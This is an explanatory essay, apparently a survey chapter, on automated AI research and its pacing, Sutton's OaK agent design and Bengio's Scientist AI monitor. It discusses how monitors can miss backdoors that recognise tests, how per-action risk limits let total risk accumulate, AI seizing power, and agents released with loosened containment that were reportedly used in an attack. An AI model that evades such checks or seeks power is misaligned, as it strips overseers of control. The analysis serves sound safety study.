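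Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two trends continues. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability that better research taste would be enough to produce runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive. They had also chosen problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may overstate how well the AI models would do on slower and vaguer work.

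Two other tests suggest that it does. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions, a skill that Jaffe and Sherburn did not test because they supplied the problems themselves. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing.

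That last result is awkward for companies that hope to keep up with self-improving AI by having AI do the safety research too. Capability researchers can usually tell within hours whether an experiment raised a score, but safety researchers have to judge whether a method will work on a future system. Automation has so far made more progress where results are easy to check.

### Why the remaining work limits the speed

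Ten times as much code at Anthropic went with roughly twice the progress. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that a research project takes one year, and that AI comes to do a share *f* of the work in no time at all. The rest still takes 1 − *f* years, so research goes faster by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *f*).

| Share of the work that takes no time | Greatest possible gain in speed |
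|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The first row uses the 12 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind that needed no human help. If those changes represented 12 per cent of all the work, making them instant would speed research up by only 14 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for no significant acceleration. But a slow start is not very reassuring, as the last two rows show. Automating the first nine-tenths of the work makes research ten times faster, and automating most of the remaining tenth makes it ten times faster again.

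However, AI's share of code changes does not measure its share of working time, and the changes it makes unaided may be the easiest. AI can also speed up the work it does not take over. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but many other combinations would fit that estimate equally well. The amount of code is also a poor measure of what the code achieves.

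The model also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work. When code takes little effort to write, they may try hundreds of ideas that didn't previously justify a week of programming. Computing power then becomes the obstacle, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that occupies a company's chips for two months. The formula leaves out skill at choosing experiments, which helps because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gets twice as much out of the same chips.

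The formula's main limitation is that it describes a single step, while self-improvement is a cycle. Each new model raises *f*, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes six months, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each improvement requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months, the third about 3.4, and the infinite series would finish in two years, though in reality some physical limit would stop it first. If each improvement requires three times as much research, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Good's explosion depends on which case is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky named this as the main uncertainty in 2013, and the measurements of 2026 have not settled it. METR's researchers found no sign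 of strongly diminishing returns, but they had only about a year of data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Employees ask for a brake

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171.

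Many of the signers run the research they want to be able to slow. They include Amodei and Clark; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory; and Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on the off-switch game and now leads safety and alignment work at Google. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that they turned to the government because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that slows down alone loses its lead and hardly delays dangerous machines, so each company may want everyone to slow down and still not go first.

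The signers wanted the means to slow down to exist, including ways for rivals to check on each other, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They still went further than the group at Villa Serbelloni, who had advised waiting until machine intelligence was more developed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such arrangements themselves before the government became involved.

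### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave details on 30 November. He wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposes that a company that develops a model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

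In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the network). No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

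In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. The figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
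| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever the staff have learned. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than two to three days. The 14-day wait looks like a smaller sacrifice but achieves more because it slows every cycle. Even the longer wait may achieve less than the table suggests. Lifland assumed that it would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company could try to advance in steps too small to qualify.

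Lifland welcomes the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about the overall plan. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years of slower progress to learn how to make a superintelligence safe. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States cannot slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China. They would resume only if China refused, and then go as slowly as they could without losing the race.

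The disagreement is mainly about how long alignment will take. If researchers need another year, a slowdown inside the United States might be enough, but if they need ten, it would be far from enough. Neither side can measure this. Amodei's plan depends on alignment being quick, while Lifland's would make sense even if it were, though it would delay the medical and scientific benefits that Amodei hopes for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

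### Bans and promises

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. The bill has not become law, and the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that it would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement alone as a priority for the next Congress.

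A narrower ban would still have to define which uses of AI it covers. All the leading companies would already be breaking a ban on every use of AI in building AI, while a company could comply with a ban on full self-improvement by keeping one engineer to approve the machines' work. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it regulates when a company may use a model, not how much the model does. A narrower ban also would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind counts recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data, new technical approaches, and better coordination among many AI agents.

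On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by his office, reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Because China is a G20 member, this would include it, as Lifland's plan requires. But a principle of human control doesn't specify how much control is enough, and the engineer who approves everything would satisfy a weak version of it.

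### Doubts about the whole debate

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. The criticism has some force against compulsory testing and resident evaluators, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new one. It applies less to the waiting period, which would hold back whichever company had just built the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up.

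Others doubt that there is anything to regulate. The futurist Ramez Naam was sceptical of rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that companies hide this by claiming their models will work it out for themselves. He calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

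The age of an idea is not evidence against it, and the studies by METR and by Jaffe and Sherburn supply some of the details that Newport finds missing. They show that AI is already speeding up parts of AI research, but not that this will lead to superintelligence. Salvaggio also fairly notes that talk of an intelligence explosion peaked just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

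Newport's second argument holds even if he is wrong about what is possible. He thinks people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology in history will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is an attack in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly because it wanted a good result. He recommends that the companies stop pursuing superintelligence and make useful products. McCarthy complained in 1998 that researchers had settled for something very similar, which Newport would consider progress.

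## Richard Sutton's call to return to the study of intelligence

Unlike Newport, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks AI companies are already too busy with products to ask what intelligence is. Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk, he wrote that as AI had become a huge industry, "to a large extent it has lost its way". The abstract of his May 2026 lecture at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, uses the weaker phrase "to an extent".

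McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson had complained about specialised programs. Sutton needs a different argument because he is criticising large language models, the most general AI systems so far. He thinks they lack two things that any intelligent system must have, a goal and the ability to keep learning.

### His definition of intelligence

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour, according to the Chinese text in 新浪财经's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能* (2026). He also likes McCarthy's definition, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but his own is stricter. A finished chess program that beats everyone achieves a goal, so it has some intelligence under McCarthy's definition. It does not meet Sutton's, because by "adapting" he means learning, and the program finds a good reply to each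 move without learning from the game. Much of his disagreement with the industry follows from this requirement.

Sutton would like a general science of mind that covers people, animals and machines. The Dartmouth proposal made language one of its main problems, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

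### The case against large language models

A language model is first trained to predict what a person would write next, and Patel suggested that this was its goal. Sutton replied that it was not a real goal, because predicting the next word does not change what comes next. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is better than another, and the model has nothing to check its answers against. He also argued that it lacks a proper model of the world, because it predicts what people would say, not what would happen.

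Patel objected that companies later train these models by reinforcement, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because the system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. This exception is large, because a model that writes software also gets a reward when its program passes the tests. The argument about goals therefore applies well to the first stage of training but poorly to the finished product.

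Sutton's argument about learning is stronger. At Tsinghua University in Beijing on 3 December 2026, he called today's models "learned machines" rather than "learning machines", according to Huxiu's *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (2026). Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it. An assistant that misunderstands a firm's filing system on Monday will misunderstand it again on Tuesday, unless it can consult a note about the mistake. The developer may use Monday's conversation to train a successor, but that takes months, and the successor has to serve every other customer too.

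Sutton thinks training beforehand can never be enough, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. He and his colleague Khurram Javed call this the "big world hypothesis" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. An agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so the agent must keep correcting it for the situation at hand. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

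In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models use enormous computing power but get their knowledge from text that people wrote, so he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them too. When Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model, Sutton said it was not a bad idea in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. He later called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of research that need not hold for the next 70, which makes it weak evidence against building such a system from a language model.

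### Learning a guess from a guess

Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, lets an agent learn before it knows how things will turn out. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation, counting later rewards for less. After each step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

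Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the agent moves, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor expects a total reward of 5. It moves to the lift, receives a reward of 1, and expects 8 from there. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

1. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.
2. The old estimate was too low by 8.2 − 5 = 3.2.
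3. The robot corrects a tenth of this error, so the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.32.

If the same thing happens again, the estimate rises to about 5.61, and with enough repetitions it approaches 8.2. The 8 is only a guess too, but the robot will correct it after the next step, and that correction will gradually feed back into the estimate for the corridor. The robot can learn without being told the right answer or waiting for the parcel to arrive. Samuel's checkers program used a forerunner of this method when it adjusted its score for a position to agree with its scores for later ones.

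Many current systems store a large batch of experience and learn from it afterwards, often by replaying samples at random, rather than learning step by step. At Tsinghua, Sutton's student Kris De Asis compared this to a penguin with a burning wing that recalls a good day's fishing and goes fishing again. He and Sutton prefer "streaming" learning, in which the agent learns from each piece of data as it arrives and then discards it. According to Huxiu, De Asis said that streaming learning had matched a leading batch method with about 1/140 of the computing. The results come from some video games and simulated robots, and batch methods still score higher on some games.

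### The OaK architecture

Sutton calls his plan for a complete mind OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. The knowledge is a set of predictions about what will happen if the agent takes an option. Every part of the system keeps learning for as long as the system runs.

Each weight in the network also has its own learning rate. In the example above, a rate of 0.5 would have raised the estimate to 6.6, and a rate of 0.01 only to 5.032. The higher rate is better if the world has changed, and the lower one if the robot was just lucky. A household robot should be quick to revise its belief about where the keys are and slow to revise what it knows about how objects fall. Standard training methods also scale the change to each weight, but mostly by a formula that people fixed in advance, whereas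 an OaK agent learns the rates as well as the weights. It predicts each outcome before seeing it, and adjusts each weight's rate according to whether earlier changes to that weight have improved its new predictions.

The third feature is the most ambitious. The agent builds its own abstractions in five steps, which Sutton illustrated at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. For a baby with a rattle, they might be:

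1. *Create a feature.* The baby comes to recognise the rattling sound.
2. *Pose a subproblem.* It tries to make the sound happen again.
3. *Learn an option that solves it.* It learns to grasp the rattle and shake it.
4. *Learn a model of the option.* It learns what follows from shaking, including a tired arm and perhaps a parent who turns round.
5. *Plan with the model.* It shakes the rattle when it wants attention.

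The agent can then use what it has learned to form more abstract features. Sutton hopes it will eventually plan in large jumps, without working out every movement. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he said a good model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He would not even build in the fact that space has three dimensions.

OaK therefore directly pursues two of the founding goals, forming abstractions and self-improvement, though it is closer to Turing's child machine than to McCarthy's programs in logic. But nobody has built it at scale. Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old knowledge as they acquire new knowledge, or gradually lose the ability to learn. One remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing little-used parts of the network with new random ones. Sutton now calls the forgetting "totally curable".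 In May, however, he admitted that reliable continual learning did not exist yet and that this was the main reason he could not show large examples, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

The agent also needs a way to decide which of countless subproblems to work on. Babies get bored with a toy when they stop learning from it, and Sutton similarly proposes rewarding the agent for its own progress in learning. This is plausible, but the agent would have to distinguish hopeless problems from ones on which progress is slow.

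### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs "fundamentally new ideas". Sutton and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

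Sutton has responded to the industry's loss of direction by founding a company. He told Yicai (2026), in *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that advanced research needs more money than his non-profit institute, Openmind, can supply. He wants to share what he learns with the world but accepts that the company will have to patent some of it for a time. He was still raising money in July. Commercial pressure may distract him, as he thinks it has distracted others.

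Openmind also has a project in Beijing to build robots sturdy enough to learn by trial and error for months. Such robots would test Sutton's ideas better than another video game would, because designers can't supply a robot with examples of everything it will encounter.

### The discoveries of 2026

In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI trained by supervised learning, which means imitating examples, cannot make novel discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he reasons that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. He argues that a model that only imitates can produce variations, but can't tell whether a departure from its examples is an improvement or a mistake.

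A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

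A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

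Both results are new and correct. Sutton would probably reply that they do not come from the kind of system he was criticising. In the same June argument, he counted AlphaProof and Claude Code among systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because a proof checker or a test of the program supplies the missing evaluation. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train their leading models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In one common method, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The two results therefore do not refute his June claim as he worded it.

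But anyone who gives this reply concedes that a system built on a language model can discover things no person knew, which is hard to reconcile with calling such models a dead end. The reply also means that the June claim applies to few important models, since the leading ones have all had more than supervised training. In Shanghai in July, Sutton went further and said that AI models cannot discover knowledge of their own, if 新浪财经 reported his words correctly. The Erdős result had already shown that this broader claim was wrong.

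The reply may also overstate the checker's role. Even a 100-step proof with ten possible choices at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to check. A system can find a long proof only if most of its guesses are good before the checker tests them. Language models learn to make such guesses partly from human mathematics, the source of knowledge that Sutton wants to do without.

Sutton's argument is stronger where results can't be checked automatically. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without training in step-by-step reasoning kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists about which ideas were good. This fits Sutton's view that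 evaluation is the weak point, although the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own. A fairly small model judged ideas much better after training on the scientists' ratings, so human data can supply some of the missing judgement.

The Riemann proof also doesn't answer Sutton's complaint that the field neglects understanding. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

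### Safety as a distraction

At Tsinghua, Sutton reportedly advised researchers who want to understand intelligence not to let commercial applications, specialist knowledge or the search for optimal methods distract them. He added that even safety should not distract them, nor should privacy or interpretability. This account comes from a Huxiu reporter who attended, and its Chinese wording may not match Sutton's exact words. He thought people might create machines more intelligent than themselves within 15 years, and called this the greatest intellectual achievement in history.

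The remark fits what he has published in English. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) writes that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. In September 2025 he said that some organisations and people stir up fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He also believes that sharing advanced knowledge openly makes misuse less likely. Open sharing would prevent a few companies from monopolising the technology, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse it, and he does not explain why the first effect would outweigh the second.

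The Tsinghua remark is reasonable as advice about concentration. Someone trying to work out how a squirrel learns may do it better without also writing a safety case. But the advice depends on the assumption that either other people will do the safety work in time or the work can wait. McCarthy made the second assumption in 1972, when he expected people to understand intelligence before they built it.

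### Why he welcomes more intelligent machines

Sutton thinks that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave Patel four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

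Yudkowsky could accept most of this argument and still draw the opposite conclusion about how to feel. The fourth step is the least certain, since the most intelligent people do not usually run countries, though Bostrom argues that machines with goals would have reason to seek power as an intermediate aim. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries with no shared philosophy have still agreed to limit some weapons.

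Sutton has other reasons for welcoming the change. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks they should be proud to succeed. He divides the history of the universe into ages of dust, stars, life and design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it quickly. In a debate in Beijing in June, reported in 新经济观澜's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026), he called people the midwives of this last age. He also thinks the world is in a "pretty bad" state, so he fears change less than someone who likes the world as it is.

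The anthropologist Xiang Biao, his opponent in Beijing, answered that language models belong to the age of copying, because they depend on the huge quantity of standardised text modern societies produce. Xiang wanted international limits confining AI to particular uses. He pointed out that it is much easier to train a machine to kill someone than to look after their health, because killing is a single task with an easily measured result.

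OaK raises another doubt about the age of design. Sutton hopes the core of the program will fit on about five pages, which people could well understand. But they might still not understand the mind that develops from it after years of setting its own problems, just as parents can know how a child learns without knowing what the child thinks.

Even if succession is inevitable, it could take different forms, and Sutton told Patel that some outcomes would be worse than others. Patel asked whether people should at least give machines good values, as they try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future. But he thought it very important that change be voluntary. Change can be voluntary only if machines respect people's refusal, and making sure that they do is part of the alignment problem.

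### Machines that outgrow their tests

The ability Sutton most wants to add, learning after release, would also make safety tests less useful. When a company tests a model with fixed weights, it releases the same network it tested, so the evidence is at least about the right system, though the model may behave differently in use. An OaK agent would begin to change on its first day of use, so 3,000 trials without misbehavior would show only that it seldom misbehaved before release.

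Copies of the same robot would also become different from one another. If a company sold 10,000 household robots, it would soon have 10,000 different machines to test, and repeating the 3,000 trials on each one every month would take 30 million trials a month. The designers also could not list in advance what to test, because each robot would invent its own subproblems. A robot's basic reward could stay the same, but people would know less about how it might pursue that reward.

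Sutton has described a similar danger. He expects future AI systems to send out copies of themselves to learn about a subject, such as Indonesia, and then to absorb what the copies bring back. He warned Patel that this material might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could change or even destroy the system that absorbed it. He presented this as a security problem for the AI systems, but it is equally a problem for the people who tested them.

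Sutton could answer that a machine that keeps learning can also unlearn bad behaviour, whereas a fixed model repeats its mistakes until someone replaces it. People could supervise a learning machine continually, as employers do with new employees. That would work for faults that show in its behaviour, but to catch a change in its goals before it acts on them, supervisors would need the interpretability research that Sutton reportedly told his audience at Tsinghua to ignore.

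## Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build a very intelligent system that has no goals, which Sutton thinks is impossible. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In the launch statement of LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, he says he changed the direction of his research in 2023 after seeing how fast private laboratories were moving towards AGI.

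*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have pursued intelligence and agency together for decades because they took the human mind as their model. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" with intelligence but no agency, which would explain what it observes and answer questions without trying to bring anything about. It would still have to use language and form abstractions, as the founders wanted, but unlike the machine in Minsky's 1955 research plan, it would not seek goals. The founders also hoped that people would come to understand intelligence, whereas Bengio wants a machine that understands the world and can explain it to people.

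### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and his colleagues think that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. A completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent but can't carry out a plan. Having a goal means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only fits its predictions to past weather has no preference about whether it rains.

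Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability. It would also have no memory of its own. Each question would go to a fresh copy, so the same question would always get the same answer. The system would therefore have no way to keep track of a scheme that takes weeks, unless the questions themselves supplied the missing information. For this reason, Bengio and his colleagues suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of the questions.

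The system has two parts. The world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a weight:

weight of theory T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If the longer theory makes the observed data 4,096 times as probable as the rival does, it ends up four times as likely as its rival.

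The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and his colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network.

Language models learn to imitate what people write, which may include lies and expressions of a wish to survive. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would look for an explanation of why they did. If a company says its drug is safe, the explanation may be that the drug is safe, that the company is mistaken, or that it wants to sell the drug. The system would estimate the probability of each explanation without adopting the company's aims.

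For any given data and starting assumptions, there is only one correct set of probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues therefore expect more computing power to bring a system closer to those probabilities and make it safer, whereas they think agents become more dangerous as they grow more capable. They acknowledged that researchers had so far used the necessary methods only for short theories in narrow subjects.

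### Checking another system's actions

LawZero's first planned use for Scientist AI is to check what other AI systems are about to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose that the world model finds three theories about the patch:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does what its description says | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
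| It contains a mistake that may crash the servers | 0.25 | 10% | 2.5% |
| It opens a back door for an attacker | 0.05 | 90% | 4.5% |
| Average | | | about 7.1% |

If the operator sets a limit of 1 per cent, the check blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent and allow the patch. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated risk comes from the least likely theory.

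The operator could then run the patch on an isolated computer. If this test would reveal the mistake or the back door 95 per cent of the time, and it finds neither, the chance of harm falls to about 0.6 per cent and the patch can go ahead. This calculation assumes that the back door can't recognise a test, so a good world model would also have to consider a back door that can. Scientist AI would help with research in the same way. It would suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry it out.

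The check fails if the world model never generates the dangerous theories. If it generated only the first theory, the check would approve the patch. Bengio and his colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the system with all existing scientific theories, but they do not claim it would find every theory that matters.

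The limit also blocks useful work, since about 93 in 100 patches like this one would do no harm. An operator who keeps losing such work may raise the limit. A low limit on each action may still allow a large total risk. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of harm, every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is over 99 per cent.

A later version of the design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it withholds the answer. If the chance of harm is 7.1 per cent with the answer and 0.1 per cent without it, answering multiplies the odds by about 76. If the chance is already 5 per cent without the answer, the increase is only about 1.4 times. This comparison avoids blaming the system for dangers that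 exist anyway, but it assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, which may be wrong for a patient who needs treatment. The paper also acknowledges that small risks can add up, and suggests a fixed risk budget for a whole period of use as one remedy.

### What LawZero has done so far

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). The money will help to open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026).

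Most of what LawZero has published on Scientist AI is theory. The July 2026 safety case, by Bengio, Richardson and their colleagues, describes what the software must do to separate claims from facts, but does not give a finished method for doing it. The argument is therefore about a system that meets certain requirements, and LawZero has not yet shown that it can build one.

The 2025 plan was to begin by adapting an existing language model to do the checking, and only later to train a new system from scratch. The adapted checker could be useful, but it may lack the design's main advantage because it would start from a model trained to imitate people, and Bengio considers such training one of the sources of danger.

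### Oracles, tools and services

Researchers had long discussed an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Much of that work assumed that a superintelligence already existed and asked how to contain it. Bengio and his colleagues instead want to train the system so that it never develops preferences.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a criticism of the organisation that became MIRI. He distinguished agents from tools. Both might calculate which action would best achieve some result, but an agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows a person the calculation and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility of building very capable AI as a tool.

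The user of a very capable tool may end up following its advice on trust, because nobody can check a 500-page plan for curing a disease at a glance, as a driver can check a suggested route. Karnofsky's distinction concerns who carries out the plan and does not by itself ensure that the plan is honest. Scientist AI is partly an attempt to make the system honest through the way it learns.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, limited resources and limited time. One service might design a drug, another look for side effects and another plan the trial. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including develop better AI, but no service would need a lasting goal of its own.

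Drexler's services can act and have goals, as long as the goals are narrow, while Scientist AI would have knowledge of every subject but would not act. Large language models fit Drexler's forecast only partly. Companies often give separate copies of a model separate jobs, but the same network can do all of them. Each copy's limits therefore depend on its instructions and permissions, which a company can widen in a few minutes.

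### Whether useful AI has to be an agent

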